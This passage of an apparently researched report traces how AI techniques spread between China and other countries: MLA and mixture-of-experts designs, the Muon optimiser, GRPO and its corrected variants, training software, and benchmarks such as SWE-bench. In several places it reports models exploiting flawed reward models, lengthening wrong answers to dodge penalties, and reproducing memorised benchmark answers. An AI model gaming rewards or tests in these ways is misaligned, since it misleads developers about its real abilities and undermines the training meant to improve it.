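Most of the numbers in the table match DeepSeek's, but the Korean team also used research published after DeepSeek-V3. It cites DeepSeek for MLA, Moonshot's findings for its choice of 64 attention heads, and a 2025 paper by researchers from Alibaba for a gate that adjusts each head's output.

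The evidence that Mistral Large 3, from France, reuses DeepSeek-V3's architecture is weaker. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives the model 675 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion per token. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025), the language part has a "granular" mixture of experts and 673 billion weights, of which it uses 39 billion. These figures are very close to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion and 37 billion, so reuse is plausible. But two teams could arrive at similar totals with different parts, so matching attention settings in the configuration file would be much better evidence.

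The largest open-weight releases of 2026 combine parts from several laboratories. Moonshot AI's page *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers for the company's 2.8-trillion-weight model. Of these, 24 use MLA and 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka writes that the model's compressed experts have essentially the same design as those in Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia. K3 also dropped rotary encoding.

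For K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, Moonshot replaced MLA in those 24 layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. This method uses a small learned component to select up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each token to attend to, whereas MLA attends to all of them. DeepSeek had described the method in its V3.2 report in December 2025, and its competitor Moonshot released a model using it within a year. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses designs from both companies, including Moonshot's KDA and DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention.

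DeepSeek's methods haven't replaced the alternatives everywhere. Raschka notes that Meta's Muse Glimmer, an American open-weight model from August 2026, uses grouped-query attention. DeepSeek had already published multi-head latent attention (MLA), so Meta could have used it instead.

### Muon, an optimiser that spread through public code

Running a model requires its architecture, but the optimiser is used only in training. Anyone can run Kimi K2 without knowing which optimiser Moonshot used, so a developer who wants to copy the optimiser needs a paper, code or someone who has used it.

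The optimiser Muon spread through a blog post and code. Keller Jordan, a developer in the United States, described it in 2024 with six collaborators and put an implementation on GitHub. At each step, the training program takes every table of weights and computes a gradient, a table of the same shape that indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts the size of each weight's change according to that weight's own recent gradients. Muon instead combines recent gradients for the whole table and evens out the result, so that the update has about the same strength in every direction, including those the raw gradient would barely have affected.

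Moonshot tested whether Muon worked beyond small models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the company added weight decay, a standard way to keep weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates for different tables of weights. It then used this version to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the model with checkpoints from the run. It was still unclear whether Muon would suit much larger models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that existing code would spend too much time on repeated calculations at the scale of Meta's 405-billion-weight model.

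Kimi K2 was more than twice that size, although it used far fewer weights per token. While Moonshot was preparing for it, some attention scores in a trial model with 53 billion weights rose above 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. This problem had been much rarer with AdamW. A common remedy, normalising the queries and keys, doesn't work with MLA because the model never computes the full keys when generating text. Moonshot had taken its optimiser from an American developer and its attention design from DeepSeek, and it needed a new method to use them together.

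Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the highest attention score S in each head after every update. If S exceeds 100, it multiplies the head's main query and key weights by √(100/S), which multiplies their contribution to the score by 100/S. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error, and published the complete procedure.

The method has since returned to the United States in this extended form. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American start-up, cites Jordan's post and code as well as Moonshot's K2 report. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on an Nvidia design with 30 billion weights and a related one with 72 billion. Muon did at least as well as AdamW on both, and improved further when each training step covered more text, while AdamW did not. In September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in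 LLM Pretraining* described Muon as increasingly common in pretraining.

Individual researchers may also have helped Muon spread. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) lists Jianlin Su as a co-author of Moonshot's 2025 paper on Muon, and Su is also the first author of the 2021 paper on rotary encoding. A specialist who has already designed one widely used component can judge quickly whether a stranger's blog post is worth testing. The published record doesn't show how much Moonshot relied on that judgment and how much it learned from Jordan's code.

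### Borrowing or independent invention

Two models can share a design because one team copied the other, because both used the same earlier work, or because both solved the same problem independently. The best evidence of copying is an admission by the developer. Moonshot's account of K2 is unusually convincing because Liu also explains what the company tried first and why it stopped pursuing a different design.

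Matching arbitrary numbers are almost as informative. Neither MLA nor mixture of experts requires exactly 61 layers or a width of 7,168, and a team starting afresh could have chosen 60 layers or a width of 8,192. A.X K2 matches DeepSeek-V3 on both, and on the size and number of its experts, so coincidence is very unlikely. Determining whether a developer copied only the design or also started from someone else's weights would require comparing the weights themselves.

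A shared general idea is much weaker evidence. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another South Korean model, describes three linear attention layers for every ordinary attention layer, and no position encoding. Kimi K3 has nearly the same ratio and also lacks position encoding. Both reports date from July 2026, so neither team is likely to have copied the other's finished model. But Moonshot had published a smaller model with K3's basic design in 2025, which the Korean team could have read about. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, notes that Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M1, both Chinese, use similar combinations. All these developers wanted to process long texts with fewer computing resources than ordinary attention in every layer would need, and three to one is an obvious ratio to try. The resemblance suggests a common body of published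 research but doesn't show which source each team used.

Even the inventor of a method can be hard to identify. Cottier and colleagues tried to trace pre-normalisation, which changes where in each layer a transformer rescales its numbers. One later paper credited GPT-2 and BERT, but the team found no explicit mention of the technique in the BERT paper, and the GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on image recognition that used a different architecture. The team chose a 2019 paper by two Meta researchers as the earliest known use in a transformer, but would have credited other work under a different rule for what counts as the same invention.

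DeepSeek could also have taken rotary encoding either from Llama or directly from Su's paper. The resulting network would be identical, so a family tree of architectures can show that the method was in use in China in 2021, in the United States in 2023 and in China again in 2024, but not that it returned to China from the United States.

Closed models leave the largest gap in the record. Moonshot and SK Telecom release their model weights, so outsiders can see that both use MLA. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their closed models, so either could have adopted a Chinese design without anyone outside knowing. The record therefore probably understates how much American companies have taken from Chinese research.

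## How reinforcement-learning methods spread between countries

As with optimisers, outsiders can learn little from a model's weights about how its developer used reinforcement learning, so they depend on papers, code and people. They can trace the whole route of one method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), through public records. DeepSeek derived it in 2024 from an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017, and laboratories in Singapore, France and the United States then adopted and corrected it.

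### Policy, reward and advantage

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. A language model is a policy because it gives every possible next token a probability. The reward is a number a grader gives an attempt, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The training program changes the model according to the advantage, which is the reward for an answer minus the model's expected reward on that question. It makes the answer's tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. The reward alone doesn't distinguish a correct answer to a question the model almost always solves, which teaches it very little, from a rare correct answer to a hard question, which is worth reinforcing. In practice, the difficulties are estimating the expected reward and keeping each change to a safe size.

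### PPO and its second network

OpenAI's method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), addresses the size of each change. Collecting attempts is expensive, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to use each batch for several updates. With earlier methods, repeated updates on the same attempts often changed the policy so much that it stopped working. PPO compares each action's new probability with its probability at the time of the attempt:

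r = new probability / old probability

The training program then maximises this quantity, where A is the advantage:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%. Raising the probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If an update lowers the token's probability instead, the limit doesn't apply, so later updates can still correct the mistake.

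Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. They scaled the robot scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Across seven robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on how much each update could change the policy.

PPO normally estimates the expected reward with a second network, called a value model or critic, which trains alongside the policy and predicts the reward still to come in an unfinished attempt. The critic required little computation in the robot experiments, where the policy had only two hidden layers of 64 units. In 2022, OpenAI used PPO to train language models on human preferences, and other developers followed. In this work, the critic was usually about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic is also hard to train, because the grader usually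 scores only a finished answer, yet the critic has to predict that score accurately at every token.

### How GRPO does without the second network

DeepSeek published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. The derivation starts from the definition of the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the answers that the model might give to a question. A program can estimate an average by taking a sample, so it doesn't need a trained network to predict it. For each question, GRPO works as follows:

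1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The program calculates the group's mean reward and standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.
4. It gives each answer the advantage A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
5. It applies PPO's clipped update, using the answer's advantage for every token in it.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The table gives the results for other groups of eight.

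| Correct answers out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which applies GRPO to reasoning in Korean, scores correct answers +2 and wrong ones −2. If these were the only rewards, they would produce exactly the advantages in the table. A team can therefore borrow the method without copying another team's scoring scale.

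If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Programs avoid the error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) shows. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question, despite the computation used to generate eight answers. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a common remedy, keeping only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

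These wasted groups make the choice of questions very important. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. With 64 answers, the number DeepSeek used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance is still 53%. GRPO needs no critic, but it needs many answers per question, while PPO usually needs only one.

The method also gives every step in an answer equal credit, whether or not the step was useful. *A Brief Overview* (2026) lists this as a known weakness. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step, but this requires a grader that can judge unfinished answers.

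DeepSeek kept one more safeguard from earlier language-model training, a penalty when the model's token probabilities move too far from those of a reference copy. The formula for estimating the penalty came from a 2020 note by Schulman, PPO's first author. The penalty's weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1. Many later teams dropped the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to change a great deal.

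GRPO raised the score of a model with seven billion weights on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model's score on a Chinese mathematics test also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%, even though the practice questions resembled two English benchmarks.

### Rewards that a program can check

*DeepSeekMath* graded answers with a reward model, a network trained to judge them. Such a network makes mistakes, and the model in training can learn to exploit them for high scores. For many problems, an ordinary program can grade the answer instead, by comparing a number with the known solution, running code against tests, or checking that a reply has the requested number of paragraphs.

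Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*. The team at Ai2 and the University of Washington used it as the last stage of training on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, rewarding the model only if a program confirmed its answer. Ai2 released the practice problems, the training code and the weights from before and after this stage, so outsiders could repeat it or measure its effect.

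Ai2's reinforcement-learning stage had a modest effect. It raised the largest model's MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3, but the previous training stage had lowered that score from 63.4, so roughly half of the gain was a recovery. The score on a test of simpler school problems rose from 94.2 to 95.5, and the score on one programming test fell slightly. Ai2 was still using PPO, and the model had already been through two rounds of post-training.

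DeepSeek is unlikely to have taken the idea of checking answers with a program from Ai2, since it released a preview of R1 in November 2024, the same month as *Tülu 3*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning had greatly improved the reasoning of its o1 model, without publishing the method. Any laboratory could learn from that announcement that reinforcement learning was promising for reasoning, and checking answers with a program was an obvious thing to try.

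### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek used GRPO and program-checked rewards together to train a much larger model. It posted the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September. That version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes two models.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped the usual training on worked examples. It gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Programs rewarded correct answers and the requested layout, but not any particular way of reasoning.

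During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Long answers like these suit GRPO better than PPO, because PPO uses a critic to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when the model may abandon its approach halfway through.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the final R1 in four further stages, and each of the first three produced an intermediate model. The table adds AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model scores replies to everyday requests.

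| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Trained the base model on thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Retrained the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning sampled from Dev2 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
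| R1 | Reinforcement learning with both program-checked and learned rewards | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. The later training stages mostly made the model more usable, and training on readable examples at first lowered its AIME score by almost 19 points. R1's final score was about the same as the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for o1. The 2024 contest had only 30 problems, so each was worth 3.3 percentage points.

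Leaked test questions could have helped a little. The base model's training text ran to July 2024, five months after the contest, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that its filter couldn't catch reworded questions. DeepSeek also mentions there that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible attempts from the start. GRPO needs such attempts because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. A laboratory that applies the method to a weaker base model should expect a smaller gain.

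Building the graders took considerable work. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably. For more than 7,000 programming problems whose official tests were not public, it had an earlier model write tests, then kept only the tests that correct programs passed and faulty ones failed. For everyday requests it had to use learned reward models, and in one experiment the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

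The reinforcement learning was cheap compared with training the base model. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the total, including the later stages, at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Many laboratories outside China could afford that if they had a strong base model.

### How laboratories abroad adopted and corrected GRPO

Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. American releases from early 2025 support her claim. In February, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO in an updated version of its smallest Tülu 3 model. Meta applied GRPO to software repair the same month in its SWE-RL project. The grader compared each proposed fix with the one human programmers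 had made, and the model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Nvidia combined American and Chinese work in Llama-Nemotron Ultra. It started with a Llama model, trained it on R1's answers, and then used GRPO to train it on science problems.

Others found that the published formula didn't work well on its own. *GRPO++*, Wolfe's guide to the method's later versions, lists problems including unstable training, a loss of variety in the answers, and excessive length, especially in wrong answers. Several teams outside DeepSeek at first failed to match R1's results, and Wolfe suspects that the preprint left out necessary details.

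In a March 2025 paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, researchers at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore traced the excessive length to the formula itself. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore carries a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000, so the model can reduce the penalty on each token by making wrong answers longer. The team also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, which triples the advantages when one answer in eight is correct but only doubles them when half are. This gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

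Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. The researchers also questioned the most famous claim about R1-Zero, that reinforcement learning had taught it to reflect on its own reasoning. They found similar reflection in answers from DeepSeek's base model, before any reinforcement learning.

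The French company Mistral published its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025, with a paper on how it had changed GRPO. Mistral removed the penalty for moving away from a reference copy, stopped dividing by each answer's length, and discarded groups in which every answer had the same result. It also raised the upper clipping limit, a change that came from DAPO, a Chinese reproduction of R1. The upper limit matters most for rare tokens. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, so the model is slow to adopt unusual but useful steps. Mistral trained the larger version of Magistral without examples from any other reasoning model, and reported that its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. This is good evidence that the method did not depend on anything peculiar to DeepSeek's models.

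In November 2025 the American laboratory Ai2 published Olmo 3, which it trained using a Chinese method with corrections from both Singapore and China. Ai2 removed the reference penalty, raised the upper limit and did not divide by the standard deviation. Each batch contained eight answers to each of 64 questions, according to Wolfe, who considers overly small batches one of the most common mistakes in this kind of training.

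### Chinese revisions and their return to the United States

Chinese laboratories were also revising the method. In June 2025, the Shanghai company MiniMax changed the clipping for its M1 model. In PPO, a token that passes the clipping limit stops contributing to the update. MiniMax found that this often happened to words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning. Its version, CISPO, caps how strongly a token can count but lets every token keep contributing.

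Alibaba's Qwen team had trouble training mixture-of-experts models because a small update can lead the router to choose different experts for the same token. The token's probability then jumps for reasons that have little to do with the answer's quality. The team's method, GSPO, published in July 2025, clips each answer as a whole instead of clipping its tokens separately. It multiplies the probability ratios of all n tokens in the answer and takes the nth root before clipping, so a jump at one token makes little difference. Alibaba used GSPO to train later versions of Qwen 3.

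Meta and university researchers compared several of these variants in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted a curve to the early part of each run and checked whether it predicted the rest. Some choices changed the level at which performance flattened out, while others changed only how quickly the model reached it. CISPO and GSPO both reached a higher level than DAPO's form of clipping. Meta's recommended recipe uses CISPO and MiniMax's practice of calculating the model's final probabilities at higher numerical precision. The recipe also worked in a single run of 100,000 chip-hours.

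This is some of the clearest evidence of a frontier method moving from China to the United States. Meta tested the alternatives on a scale few others could afford, named the Chinese method it chose, and published the comparison for anyone to use, including MiniMax.

GRPO remains the usual starting point in 2026. *SPS* (April 2026) calls it one of the most widely adopted algorithms for training language models. DeepSeek kept it for V3.2 in December 2025, with changes that reuse the experts chosen while the model was generating answers and ignore wrong answers that are too outdated. Z.ai's February 2026 report on GLM-5 describes GRPO with a correction from another Chinese company, Ant Group. Developers of closed models may also use some form of GRPO, or a better, unpublished method.

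The name GRPO has become less informative as the method has spread. *AgentMath* (2025) describes its method as GRPO but leaves out the reference penalty and uses DAPO's higher limit. *Reasoning Curriculum* divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, while *DeepSeekMath* divides by the length of each answer. A competitor who reads that a laboratory "uses GRPO" learns that it compares answers within a group, but does not learn most of the choices that the later papers found to matter.

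### What training software adds to the papers

The training code must specify all of these choices. It must also coordinate one program that generates answers, others that grade them and another that updates the weights, usually on the same chips. According to the supplement, each of DeepSeek's programs for R1 moved its model out of the chips' memory when it finished, and grading ran in the background because code takes a long time to test. DeepSeek generated the answers with vLLM, an open-source program from the University of California, Berkeley. DeepSeek published a description of the system but not its code.

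Several open projects now provide the same functions:

- TRL comes from the French-American company Hugging Face.
- OpenRLHF is a community project that supports PPO as well as the newer methods.
- verl comes from the Chinese company ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. The DAPO team released its code on top of it.
- slime comes from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, which trains its GLM models with it. It joins Nvidia's training software to SGLang, a program for generating text that began at American universities.

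A team that downloads one of these programs also gets hundreds of preset values. Good defaults save months of trial and error, but a bad one can spread just as widely. For example, PPO has a setting called λ, which controls how much the final reward directly affects earlier tokens in an answer. The reward's direct weight is multiplied by λ for each token back from the end. Schulman and colleagues used 0.95 for their simulated robots, and most open PPO programs for language models have the same default. At 0.95, the final reward has only 0.6% of its direct weight 100 tokens before the end, so the program has to rely on the critic's predictions there.

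DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a model of 16 billion weights. PPO did much worse than GRPO at the default setting of λ, but nearly matched it with λ at 1.0. Some of GRPO's reputation may therefore come from comparisons with badly configured PPO. The finding is more credible because DeepSeek had no obvious reason to publish a result that made its own method look less special, but it rests on one model and one kind of task. GRPO still has the advantage of not needing a critic or a search for a good λ.

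The Singapore team found a similar problem in the code of popular PPO programs. Many divided by the length of each answer, some since before DeepSeek published GRPO. Their users had been training with this bias whether or not the paper they were following mentioned it.

Papers can leave out important settings. The January preprint on R1 did not give the value of ε, which limits how much training can change a token's probability, so teams that tried to copy R1 from it had to find a workable value themselves or take one from someone else's code. In the original PPO experiments, an ε of 0.2 gave the best results. In the later Nature paper, Guo and colleagues give a value of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning after the worked examples, which lets a probability rise to eleven times its earlier value before the limit applies. They warn that a low value makes the program ignore many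 tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

Formulas also leave room for interpretation. *DeepSeekMath* compares probabilities token by token, while the Nature paper writes one comparison for the whole answer. The Nature version may only be shorthand, but the two formulas would train a model differently, and a reader can't tell from the paper alone which one DeepSeek's program used. *DeepSeekMath* also doesn't say which standard deviation to use. PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, divides by one less than the number of answers by default. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, this gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54 instead of +1.73 and −0.58. This difference is harmless, but a reader can't know in advance which omissions are harmless.

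Users of the open frameworks still have to find suitable problems and write reliable graders for them. R1's practice set had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. All of the science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options. A model could earn the reward on these by guessing, so many teams now remove such questions, Wolfe notes. A laboratory abroad has to assemble its own questions, so it can improve on R1's selection.

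## How evaluations spread between countries

A laboratory that copies a training method from abroad still needs problems to practise on and a way to tell whether its model has improved. Published evaluations can supply both. Besides benchmarks, the word "evaluation" covers three other things, which can spread separately:

- Evaluation software gives the tasks to a model, lets it use tools if the tasks require them, and applies the scoring rule.
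- A leaderboard is a published ranking of the results.
- A held-out test set contains tasks that the owner keeps from developers so that they can't train on them.

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, lists a score of 80.6% for the V4 Pro model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured 74%. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in the instructions, the program through which the model acts, and the amount of text allowed. A leaderboard that mixes scores from different set-ups can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

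A team that adopts a foreign benchmark accepts its makers' view of what counts as progress. The team can also compare its model with closed models from abroad, because scoring a model requires only its answers. Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, also provide training material.

### How SWE-bench works, and how it became training material

Researchers mainly at Princeton University published *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem is a fault that somebody reported and a programmer later fixed. The test works as follows:

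1. The model receives the report of the fault and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. The evaluation software runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone.
4. It also runs tests that passed on the old code, to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.
5. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

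The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. OpenAI later had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 released the 500 it considered sound as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on that set was 80.9%.

Because a program grades each fix, tasks like this can also be used for reinforcement learning, with a reward for each fix that passes every test. GitHub has a huge number of other fixed bugs, so a team can make new training tasks without using the benchmark's problems.

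The Chinese company ByteDance adapted an American test, SWE-bench, to make *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,632 problems in seven programming languages. It also released 4,723 problems for reinforcement learning and the procedure for making more, which American developers could then download. *SETA* (2026) is about producing large numbers of training tasks for models that work through a computer's command line.

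A benchmark with an automatic grader gives a team much of what it needs for reinforcement learning, unlike a set of exam questions that experts have to mark.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

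In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% figure is easy to misread because OpenAI examined only problems that were hard for its model. The 82 defective problems are about 16% of the full 500. Even if all the others were sound, a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

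Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about what they remembered, and all three reproduced details of some of the original problems or repairs. When given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash gave the repair with its exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software.

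OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it published examples that readers can check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also calls the benchmark "flawed". OpenAI did not test any Chinese models for knowledge of the answers, but those models could also have learned them, since the code is public everywhere.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from the American company Scale AI. OpenAI found some leaked answers in it too, but far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. Other developers have adopted the new test while still using the old one. DeepSeek still reported a SWE-bench Verified score for V4, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores on both.

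### Which benchmarks developers share

The Beam report compares its model with two American and five Chinese models on programming tasks. Most of the tests are American. Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro and SWE Atlas, which tests how well a model understands code. Stanford University and the Laude Institute made Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 also appears in DeepSeek's September report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Both reports give the same scores for three Chinese models: 90.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.2 for GLM-5.3. Separate test runs would be unlikely to match on all three, so the Beam team probably copied published results. Copying saves the cost of running every competitor's model, but it repeats any mistake or favourable setting in the original test.

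DeepSeek reported two newer versions of Terminal-Bench as well, which give a very different picture.

| Model | Developer's country | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | China | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 88.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
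| Kimi K3 | China | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 87.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

All six models score within three points of each other on version 2.1, but their scores span more than 31 points on version 3.0, where both American models are ahead of all four Chinese ones. Someone who saw only the version 2.1 scores would conclude that the Chinese models had caught up. The newer results are more believable because they come from DeepSeek, which had no obvious reason to publish scores that put its own model behind.

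Benchmarks from China and Hong Kong are also used abroad. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology led the development of Toolathlon, which tests whether a model can complete long tasks using many different software tools. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM tested its largest fully open model on a version of Toolathlon, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model scored highest among the open-weight models compared. (The model is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) Google's published results for Gemini 3 Pro include OmniDocBench, a document-reading test from Shanghai AI Laboratory. A developer that wants a high score on either test has to work on skills that researchers in Hong Kong or Shanghai chose to measure.

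### What held-out tests protect

One way to keep a benchmark useful is to publish practice questions and withhold the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. It calls one of its test sets "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen the questions. Testing a closed model always involves some exposure, since the tester has to send the questions to computers that run the developer's service.

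Who can see a withheld test also matters. Epoch AI publishes only a small sample of FrontierMath, its benchmark of research-level mathematics. OpenAI, which paid for the original problems, received most of them with their solutions, but its competitors did not. Epoch kept the rest from OpenAI for independent testing.

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 included two held-out sets: the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, its unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's model was five points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 16 points behind on PortBench (44% to 60%) and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2.

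Training on leaked questions could explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it. The model was also an estimated 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges. The held-out PortBench also tests a different skill from SWE-bench, because it involves rewriting a whole program rather than repairing one fault. The held-out results are good evidence that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks made its model look stronger than it was across a wider range of tasks, but much weaker evidence of cheating.

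When a benchmark's owner withholds the questions, outsiders can't check them for defects, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench Verified, or run the test without the owner's help. They also can't train models on the questions, which is the purpose of keeping them secret. A laboratory in China can learn from PortBench that its model is bad at rewriting programs, but it has to write its own training problems to improve the model.

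### Inspect and the spread of safety testing

Safety evaluations measure what harm a model could help someone do and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Governments are more involved in this work than in ordinary benchmarking. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released its evaluation software, Inspect, under an open-source licence in May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, lists other governments among the intended users, along with companies and universities.

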